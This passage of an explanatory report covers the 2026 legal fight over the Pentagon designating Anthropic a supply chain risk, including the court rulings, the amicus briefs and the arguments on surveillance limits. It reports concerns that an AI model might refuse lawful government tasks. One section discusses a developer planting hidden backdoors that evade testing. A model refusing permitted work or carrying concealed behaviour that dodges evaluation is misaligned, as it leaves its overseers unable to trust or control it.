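The press reported several versions of this exchange. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, also dated it to early December and reported that Michael had asked about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States. A defense official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said it took place at a meeting in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile, and summarized Amodei's answer as "You could call us". Pirate Wires reported Michael as saying that the military had 90 seconds to act in his example.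 He said Anthropic agreed that this might be an exception but told him to "just call me every time something happens".

Anthropic disputes the story. A company spokesperson said that "every iteration" of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense, according to Latest News Todays' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. The company's head of policy, Heck, swore that no employee had ever told the Pentagon that Anthropic "wanted that kind of role", AIChief reported. The San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

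Even if Michael remembers the meeting correctly, his memo exaggerates it. He was describing a way for the Pentagon to get more permission than the contract gave it, and granting an exception to one restriction is very different from having a role in approving operations. But his practical complaint was reasonable, because nobody can phone a supplier and wait for an answer while a missile is 90 seconds away. According to Fine Day Radio, Michael said he had already persuaded Anthropic to make exceptions for missiles and drone swarms, but concluded that this approach did not work because he could not predict what the military would need.

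Anthropic's wording left some doubt about whether it objected to automatic missile defense. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would seem to permit it, because shooting down a missile kills nobody. But Amodei also described the weapons he objected to as ones that select and engage targets with no human involved, which automatic missile defenses do. An officer who read both descriptions might well have wanted to call Anthropic to check.

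#### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

In his March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. That risk would have been a strong argument for the designation if Anthropic had been able to do either.

Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. The model also cannot drift on its own, although Michael had warned in his memo that it might "degrade as new data is introduced". Anthropic cannot send out an update as other software companies do. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves before replacing the old one.

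Anthropic also could not enforce the two restrictions, which were purely contractual. If it had later learned of a breach, it could have complained or declined to supply the next model, but neither would have stopped an operation already under way.

In his March 24 declaration, Michael dropped the shutdown claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

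Claude can still refuse a request because of its training. For example, Anthropic has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit. After the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the San Francisco record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The military had a version that refused less often than the agency's, and could test it on its own tasks before relying on it.

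Michael's other remedy was more suppliers. After the Venezuela raid he turned to OpenAI and xAI, and by March he was also trying to bring Google's models onto classified systems. He told the podcast he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". A second model protects the military when the first one refuses, whatever the first supplier's contract says. The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to stop depending on Anthropic, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed to designate the company.

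### Could a distrusted developer hide limits in a model?

After the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, it argued that the company might tamper with a model before delivering it. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and engineers cannot read those numbers the way they read a program's code. A developer could, in principle, train a model to behave well in ordinary tests and badly in some rare situation.

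Michael warned in his memo that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. On the podcast, he worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it made things up or ignored instructions. Government lawyers said at a hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a court filing, they argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", regardless of what the contract said.

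Defenders can make the more modest argument, without accusing anyone of sabotage, that Claude's training might lead it to refuse a lawful surveillance task even if nobody at Anthropic had planned for it to do so. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles for how the model should behave. The D.C. Circuit noted that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, listed respect for "individual privacy and political freedom" among those principles. Two of the three appeals judges were receptive to this kind of concern when they heard the case in May, and both later ruled for the Pentagon. One of them, Judge Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

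This argument is flawed because it applies to every AI company. All large language models are opaque, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. The evidence for that distrust was mainly the company's contract position, its public statements and the executive's question about an operation. None of it shows that anyone at Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

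The Pentagon also had ways to check Claude for flaws. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and give the model prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. The tests can miss a carefully hidden flaw that appears only in a situation nobody thought to try, but the government offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. Michael said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government has not claimed that the audit found any.

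Hegseth had told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by signing the "any lawful use" clause. But if Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract, signing would not have made Claude any safer. Other parts of the government later trusted Anthropic with sensitive work. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the San Francisco court cited.

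### Do one supplier's terms spread through contractors?

The military often used Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so the Pentagon could be bound in practice by terms it had not negotiated. Michael complained that Anthropic was already "deeply embedded" in the department. He said it had sent engineers to work alongside its customers, while its rivals had pursued such business less aggressively.

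If the Pentagon had only canceled its own agreement with Anthropic, defense contractors and their suppliers, several levels down, could still have built Claude into their products. The military might then have learned about a restriction only when it interfered with the military's work. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not address the risk of having Anthropic as a subcontractor. Companies later had trouble tracing Claude through their supply chains, which gives that argument some support.

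Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that the department can already "manage its contractors and subcontractors" through established procedures. The department could write the "any lawful use" clause into its main contracts and require contractors to pass it on to their suppliers. A contractor that could not get Anthropic to agree would then have to use another model. Michael's memo does not mention the subcontractor problem, so the government's lawyers appear to have added that reason later.

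The Section 3252 designation was also poorly suited to preventing hidden sabotage. Justice Department lawyers told the San Francisco court that it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor with a general license could still have Claude write software for a national security system, which the Pentagon would hardly have allowed if it seriously feared sabotage. The removal order came closer to addressing that fear because it told contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon work.

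### Support from outside the government

AFPI defends both the contract demand and the designation. O'Neill argues that once a company is closely involved in national security operations, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims as serious supply-chain concerns". On that view, a supplier can be a supply-chain concern if officials doubt it will let them use its product for everything the law allows, even if they do not suspect it of sabotage.

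AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The officers' brief shows that some people with military experience opposed the designation, but the number of briefs is a poor measure of opinion because people who agree with the government often see no need to file.

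Other defenders make the narrower claim that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, took this to be Hegseth's "central point" and welcomed the September ruling as proof of it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had "never challenged" the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. It went to court because the Pentagon had also declared the company a danger to national security.

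## Why do critics call the order a dangerous precedent?

Most critics object to the government punishing Anthropic for its contract terms, or for talking about them in public, though they accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from the company. So they mainly attack the supply chain risk designation and Hegseth's directive telling military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The removal order matters to them because it put the designation into practice and extended it to contractors' work.

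In March, former officials and technology policy experts wrote in an open letter that using this power against an American company "sets a dangerous precedent", Gizmodo reported. Many others filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders submit to advise the judges. In one, 149 former federal and state judges, appointed by both Republicans and Democrats, wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) agreed that the government need not do business with the company, but argued that it cannot punish Anthropic by forbidding contractors to use its products. Former national security officials also accepted that the Pentagon may prefer another product, but their brief called the designation "punishment, not agency process", according to the Society for the Rule of Law (2026),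 several of whose members signed it.

Some free speech groups concede less. FIRE (2026), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, filed a brief in San Francisco with the Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups. In a footnote, they agree that the Pentagon generally has leeway to choose its contractors, but they call even canceling the contracts "highly suspect". Under the First Amendment, an otherwise legal act can be illegal if an official does it to punish speech. If FIRE is right, the Pentagon's freedom to drop a supplier depends partly on its reasons.

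Critics come from across the political spectrum. The American Civil Liberties Union, a federal employees' union and a group of Catholic theologians each filed a brief. So did the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group whose law firm announced the filing (BCLP, 2026). At the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, quoted a colleague's charge that the administration wanted to "destroy one of the most innovative companies in America". Some critics had money at stake, including Microsoft (2026), which told the San Francisco court that it builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon.

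### Could any contractor be next?

Four technology trade associations, led by TechNet, argued that the designation threatens every company that sells ordinary commercial products to the government. Their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) starts from a 1994 law that tells agencies to buy commercial technology where they can. Agencies usually also accept the seller's standard terms, which makes buying faster and cheaper. Those terms include the seller's usage policy. If the Pentagon can treat a term it dislikes as a national security threat, a company cannot know which clause in its standard contract might get it excluded.

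The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, worried about the Pentagon's procedure. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, signed its brief, as did the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Institute for Progress, another think tank. They put most weight on the requirement that officials find that no milder measure would work. The foundation took this to mean that a designation "should not be a first resort". It also wanted to protect the power to make designations, which it thinks will last only if officials make the findings that Congress required, so it asked for a ruling that would leave the Pentagon free to use the law properly. If the judges needed more information, they could order the department to hand over its records from the time, under seal if necessary.

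Michael's main complaint was about restrictive contract terms, and nearly all commercial software comes with some, so the same complaint could apply to many other suppliers. The government can answer that Anthropic is unusual, because few suppliers sell something as opaque as a language model while openly limiting what the military may do with it. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

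Critics had no second case like Anthropic's to cite. In June, FIRE compared the company's treatment with the administration's actions against law firms, Harvard University and the makers of an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), the federal employees' union added labor unions to the list. Those cases suggest that the administration is willing to penalize its opponents. But they involved other legal powers, so they do not show that the Pentagon will designate more suppliers.

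The Pentagon's actions have already caused problems for Anthropic's business partners. Microsoft complained in March that the Pentagon had given itself six months to switch but made the designation effective for contractors immediately. In April, TechNet reported that contracting officers were demanding compliance within days or weeks, although the removal order allowed 180 days. Some companies had used Claude to write parts of their software and could no longer tell which parts. Many had found no adequate replacement for some of Claude's work, and in some cases switching would take at least six months. A group representing small software developers told the court that its members could not tell what the ban covered.

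TechNet did not name the companies or put a dollar figure on their losses, and its members had an interest in keeping Claude. Still, the confusion it described fits what Mayer Brown was telling clients by July. Much of this cost would have arisen even if the Pentagon had followed every procedure, because removing a widely used supplier from contract work is expensive. The lack of notice and the unclear scope increased the cost.

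### Will AI companies say less about their models' limits?

FIRE and its allies made two free speech arguments. The first is that the government was trying to compel speech. Anthropic's developers decide what Claude will and will not produce, much as editors decide what goes into a newspaper, and the Supreme Court has protected similar choices by social media platforms. On this view, the government cannot order Anthropic to drop its safeguards.

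This argument fits the dispute poorly because dropping the two contractual restrictions would not have changed what Claude says. FIRE's own example is a Claude that picks targets and launches missiles without human involvement, and banning that looks more like limiting conduct than expressing an opinion.

The second argument, retaliation, works even if nothing Claude produces counts as speech. Anthropic has to show that the government harmed it because of something the company said, and would not have done so otherwise. Officials supplied much of the evidence. Hegseth complained of the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", Trump called the company "RADICAL" and "WOKE", and Michael wrote in his official memo that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department. Calvert thought Trump's and Hegseth's posts would probably help the company's case.

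Critics fear that other companies will learn to keep quiet. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, made a related prediction in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*. She expects companies to hesitate before developing "safety or ethical guardrails" that might cost them government business, and contract terms to become less negotiable. Silence would hurt the Pentagon too, because a developer usually knows better than its customers where its model fails, and an officer deciding whether to trust a model with weapons needs that information.

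The designation's defenders reply that criticism was never the problem. By Thayer's standard, an AI company can safely publish every weakness of its model as long as it does not turn those weaknesses into contract restrictions. But Michael's memo also counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk.

The evidence that companies are keeping quiet is mixed so far. In the first days, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Boeing, Lockheed, Palantir, Amazon and Google had said almost nothing in public, and called their silence "acquiescence to a precedent that will eventually be used against them". But on March 10, a day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft, itself a major Pentagon contractor, filed its brief, saying that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or allow machines to start a war on their own. That position comes close to the two restrictions.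 Trade associations also spoke up, which let their members object without signing their names. None of the critics identified a company that had held back a warning about its model, although outsiders would be unlikely to notice if one had.

### Will investors and foreign customers lose trust?

Investors in a defense supplier can plan for the risk that the Pentagon will cancel a contract. They have a much harder time planning for an order that drives away the company's other customers, as Hegseth's directive threatened to do. A group of investors who say they invest according to their values joined the Freedom Economy Business Association in a brief supporting Anthropic. According to Chambers, a legal directory, they argued that the directive and the designation both exceeded the department's powers.

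Usama Fayyad, who heads AI and data strategy at Northeastern, predicted that the label would act as a "scarlet letter" and could cause "a huge cratering" of Anthropic's sales to businesses. The company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. Duffy reported within days that some private companies were moving away from Claude. These are early reactions and forecasts. The San Francisco court blocked part of the government's action four weeks after the directives, so Fayyad's prediction was never fully tested. Neither he nor Duffy cited an investor who had pulled out of an American AI company because of the dispute.

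Duffy was more concerned about America's reputation abroad. She argued that US technology has a "trust premium" because foreigners believe American companies are independent of their government. Buyers who stop believing this have cheap alternatives. She counted five major Chinese models released in a single month, most of them easy to adapt. Chinese models that anyone can run and modify had overtaken their American counterparts in downloads on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. She also repeated Ball's observation that the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk but had not designated any Chinese AI company.

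The shift toward Chinese models began before February, so the dispute cannot have caused it, and Duffy named no foreign buyer who had switched because of the dispute. Defenders of the Pentagon could add that allied armed forces also want suppliers who will not withhold lawful uses. The June export controls gave foreign customers a more direct reason to worry, because they cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models for nearly three weeks. A different department imposed those controls, but foreign customers may not care which one was responsible.

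### Will the military lose good suppliers?

In March, 22 former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, filed a brief in San Francisco accusing civilian leaders of using national security powers for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", Newsday reported. They warned that this endangers the Pentagon's partnerships with technology companies, which could leave troops with worse equipment. In April, former service secretaries told the D.C. Circuit that it was also dangerous to warn other businesses away from a company for reasons unrelated to national security, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

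Microsoft described the same danger for contractors, who now have to plan for the possibility that a dispute over terms will end in a designation. Some may decide that government work is not worth the risk, and the military would then lose access to their best products. This is most plausible for a company that earns little from the Pentagon and a great deal from other customers, because signing a small contract might put its whole business at risk.

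The leading developers, however, have not deserted the Pentagon. When Michael looked for more suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all willing to deal with him. Smaller companies may be staying away, but a company that never bids leaves no public record of why, and neither Microsoft nor TechNet gave an example.

### What happens to surveillance limits that exist only in contracts?

In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argue that a promise to use AI only lawfully would not prevent mass surveillance. They describe at length what the Pentagon already buys. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from smartphones in the United States for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval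 to search the data. The military's Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Five parts of the department bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

Agencies can make these purchases because the main privacy laws are old. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by communications companies, but it does not cover the brokers who sell such data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records. Intelligence agencies say the ruling does not apply to data they buy.

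The two groups give the example of phone location records, which may come without names. An AI model can match the phones to their owners, add the owners' browsing and social media posts, and do this for thousands of people far faster than human analysts could.

The groups also distrust the government's judgment of what is lawful. For years, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly every phone call in the country under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. Government lawyers had decided in secret that all the records were relevant. People who sue over such programs often lose because they cannot prove they were watched or because the government declares the evidence a state secret.

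When Michael said that mass surveillance of Americans was already prohibited, he may have meant something different by the term than Amodei did. A 2016 Pentagon manual allows the department's intelligence units to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it, and defines that information to include anything for sale to the public. An officer could follow the manual and still do what Amodei was trying to rule out.

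But a usage policy is also a weak protection. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and its ban did not bind other developers. The ACLU and CDT also noted a press report that Anthropic had not objected to Claude being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That data can include messages between Americans and foreigners, which the government collects without a warrant. Anthropic went to court over mass surveillance, but it had apparently accepted a use of Claude that civil liberties groups would not.

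A supplier's main way to enforce a usage limit is to stop working with a customer that breaks it. Duffy argued that this is why the Pentagon's response matters for other companies' contracts. If the government can punish a supplier for leaving, or for refusing to change its terms, every limit in every military contract depends on the government's willingness to respect it.

Part of what critics feared has already happened. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, including their ban on mass surveillance, and says it has stopped using the company's products. The ACLU and CDT found no equivalent ban in existing law. The Pentagon may not have stopped entirely, since TechNet cited a news report in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has since used a language model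 for mass surveillance of Americans. Most examples of AI surveillance in the ACLU and CDT brief come from other agencies. One is a border patrol program that analyzes drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles. But intelligence agencies keep such programs secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Critics who want Congress to decide

Some critics of the Pentagon do not want Anthropic to set the limits either. Duffy wrote that a company's terms of service "cannot and should not map the legal boundaries" for AI in war or government surveillance, and that this was a job for Congress. A few executives and officials were settling the question in private, and the next administration could undo any agreement they reached. She wanted lawmakers to bar the use of supply chain powers for political revenge on American companies, strengthen outside oversight and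 investigate how the Pentagon was using AI in war. At that point, Congress's contribution was a letter from four senior senators of both parties, which arrived shortly before the talks ended and asked the two sides to keep negotiating.

Four digital and civil rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, were harsher in a brief that supported neither side. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, the groups argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because people had too little time to judge whether the targets Claude selected were lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "jointly committing war crimes", including in strikes on Iran. In their view, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons didn't address the main danger, which is that people who approve targets at a machine's pace may exercise little judgment.

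Defenders of the Pentagon also want elected officials to set the limits, and they can fairly say that Congress had years to pass stricter rules and did not. They think the military should be free to do whatever Congress has left legal. Duffy and the ACLU think this gap in the law is a reason for caution, because Congress wrote most of the law before anyone could search a whole population's data with AI.

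Until Congress acts, the limits come from supplier contracts or from the Pentagon's own policies. The Pentagon can change its policies without asking anyone outside the government, but it needs the supplier's consent to remove a contract limit. Contract limits have no democratic mandate, but they last only as long as the Pentagon chooses to keep buying, and Congress can override them by law. This makes them easier to defend as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement.

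## What have the courts decided?

Two federal courts reviewed the government's actions against Anthropic and reached opposite results within a month. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the supply chain risk designation under Section 3252 and the directives Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media were illegal. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under Section 4713. The second ruling did not overturn the first, because each court reviewed a different order. But the Section 4713 designation is enough on its own to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

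### Why Anthropic had to win twice

Hegseth invoked two laws on March 3, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under Section 4713. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in an ordinary federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law against unlawful agency decisions. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, and it also challenged the directives in the trial court case, in San Francisco.

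Lin therefore had no power over the Section 4713 designation. Each designation on its own kept Claude out of the Pentagon's national security systems, so Anthropic had to get both overturned.

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26. The injunction, which lasts until a final ruling, suspended the directives and the Section 3252 designation and restored the situation that existed before February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the department from lawfully switching to another developer. The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but never asked for an emergency order against the injunction.

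In Washington, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation, made under Section 4713, during the case. Three judges refused on April 8. They said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they did not want "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets its AI while the country was at war with Iran, MeriTalk reported. They agreed to hear the case quickly. Until the final rulings, the Section 4713 designation alone kept contractors from using Claude on defense contracts.

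### Judge Lin on speech and due process

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case on the written record, without a trial, and Anthropic won every claim but one. Judge Lin began with the free speech claim, which required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it did, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

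Government lawyers argued that speech connected to a contract negotiation has no protection. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 Supreme Court case about public-sector unions, in which the justices held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. She wrote that Anthropic had been arguing about how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a larger subject than one contract.

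Lin inferred the motive from what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took this as a complaint about public pressure, since the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. Hegseth also announced the punishment on X before the formal process had begun, which she thought made little sense unless he wanted to make an example of the company. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

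The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody in the department had called them a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. She noted that in early 2026 Michael was trading drafts with Amodei and thought a deal was close, while Hegseth threatened the company and then punished it in public. She concluded that Anthropic's public criticism, not its private bargaining position, had provoked the punishment.

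Courts apply a more lenient test to the government when it acts as an employer or a customer, and the government asked Lin to use that test. She refused because banning a company from every agency and from dealings with private contractors goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had been "reticent to offer" a yes or no on whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

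Lin ruled that due process required the government to hear Anthropic before acting. The Fifth Amendment protects a company when the government damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing might have changed the result, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, a mistake the company could easily have corrected.

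The government may skip the hearing in a real emergency, but Lin found no emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install each new Claude model, so it had time to hold a hearing before any danger in a future model could take effect. Secrecy didn't justify skipping the hearing either, since the government had filed its whole record on the public docket. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese company, respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

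### Judge Lin on the statute and the remedy

Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which would exclude a supplier that argues openly about its terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Courts usually defer to the military on national security, but the designation failed even under the greatest deference because officials had given no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

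Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not discuss milder measures, and the wrong official assessed the risk. The government asked Lin to treat these lapses as harmless. She refused because Congress had put those steps in Section 3252 in place of the usual hearing, and Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked a reasoned basis. She thought the official reasons looked like a pretext because Michael wrote his memo only after Hegseth had announced the outcome, and because the government later changed its account of the danger. She compared this to the government's attempt to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, which the Supreme Court blocked in 2019 because the official explanation was contrived.

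The secondary boycott was the easiest part to decide. The government's only defense was that Hegseth's post was not a real order, since he could not have meant to exceed his powers. Lin read the post literally. It came from the head of the department and took effect immediately, and contractors had reason to fear losing future work if they ignored it.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no constitutional power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. It had briefly mentioned a few purchasing laws, but under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Judge Lin still stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, because it was retaliation and Anthropic had no hearing. A future president who gave a company notice and did not insult it might be able to issue a similar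 order.

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive, and she permanently barred agencies from carrying out the directives. The government wanted her to send the designation back to be corrected but leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done in Hesai's case. She refused because Hesai's case involved only faulty procedure, while Hegseth had no legal ground for designating Anthropic. She also denied the government's request to delay the injunction for a week. Eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Claude. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

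Lin wrote in her ruling that the government may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and nothing in her reasoning prevents the Pentagon from preferring a developer without the two restrictions. Thayer, who defended the designation in court, agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

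### How the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both. They gave the Pentagon "more deference" because its decision involved assessments of national security, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

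The case depended on the meaning of two verbs in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic wanted the court to read them in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so that they would cover only hostile acts. Katsas instead used dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it and denies some of its functions by making it refuse certain requests.

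Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI, quotes these passages in its report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The wording of the law gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, the introduction of an unwanted function, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. It also wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "adversary". Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, because that section's definition is narrower.

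The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. It cited the model's past refusals and the executive's question about an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin had considered the same incidents weak evidence because she was asking whether they made sabotage likely. Under Katsas's definition, the Pentagon needed only to show that Claude might refuse.

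Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department can reject a new model that fails its tests, as Lin had stressed, but it would then have to keep using an old one. Katsas's concern is fair, though it applies to any AI developer.

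Sections 4713 and 3252 also require a finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the two judges expected different amounts of explanation for that finding. Under Section 4713, Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. Under Section 3252, Lin had faulted Hegseth for stating his conclusion without discussing any alternatives.

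#### Notice and free speech

Hegseth had cited urgency to exclude Anthropic without prior notice. The majority held that any error in doing so was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. Because Anthropic failed to change his mind then, Katsas wrote, it "can no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier hearing. Katsas also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear the company afterward.

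This makes the notice requirement hard to enforce. The official who considers the late objection has already acted and may be defending his decision in court. If he rejects the objection, that helps to excuse the missing notice. This reasoning is also in tension with the Hesai decision five weeks earlier, in which the same court would not presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference.

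On free speech, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy is protected and that the exclusion harmed the company. But Katsas found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million agreement. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay urging safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after he refused the contract term. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether a federal action is lawful, and that Hegseth's post was about the refusal anyway.

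Katsas and Lin interpreted the same events, and each had some good evidence. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 supports Katsas, because in it he threatened a designation unless Anthropic signed and did not demand that the company stop talking. Michael's memo supports Lin, because he counted statements to the press as part of the risk, and the Pentagon relied on the memo under both laws.

The judges also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the designation together with a government-wide ban and a secondary boycott, which are hard to explain as contract decisions. Katsas reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Lin also required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. These differences only partly reconcile the rulings, because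 Lin also found that retaliation motivated the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day and for the same stated reasons.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, would have ruled for Anthropic. She concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

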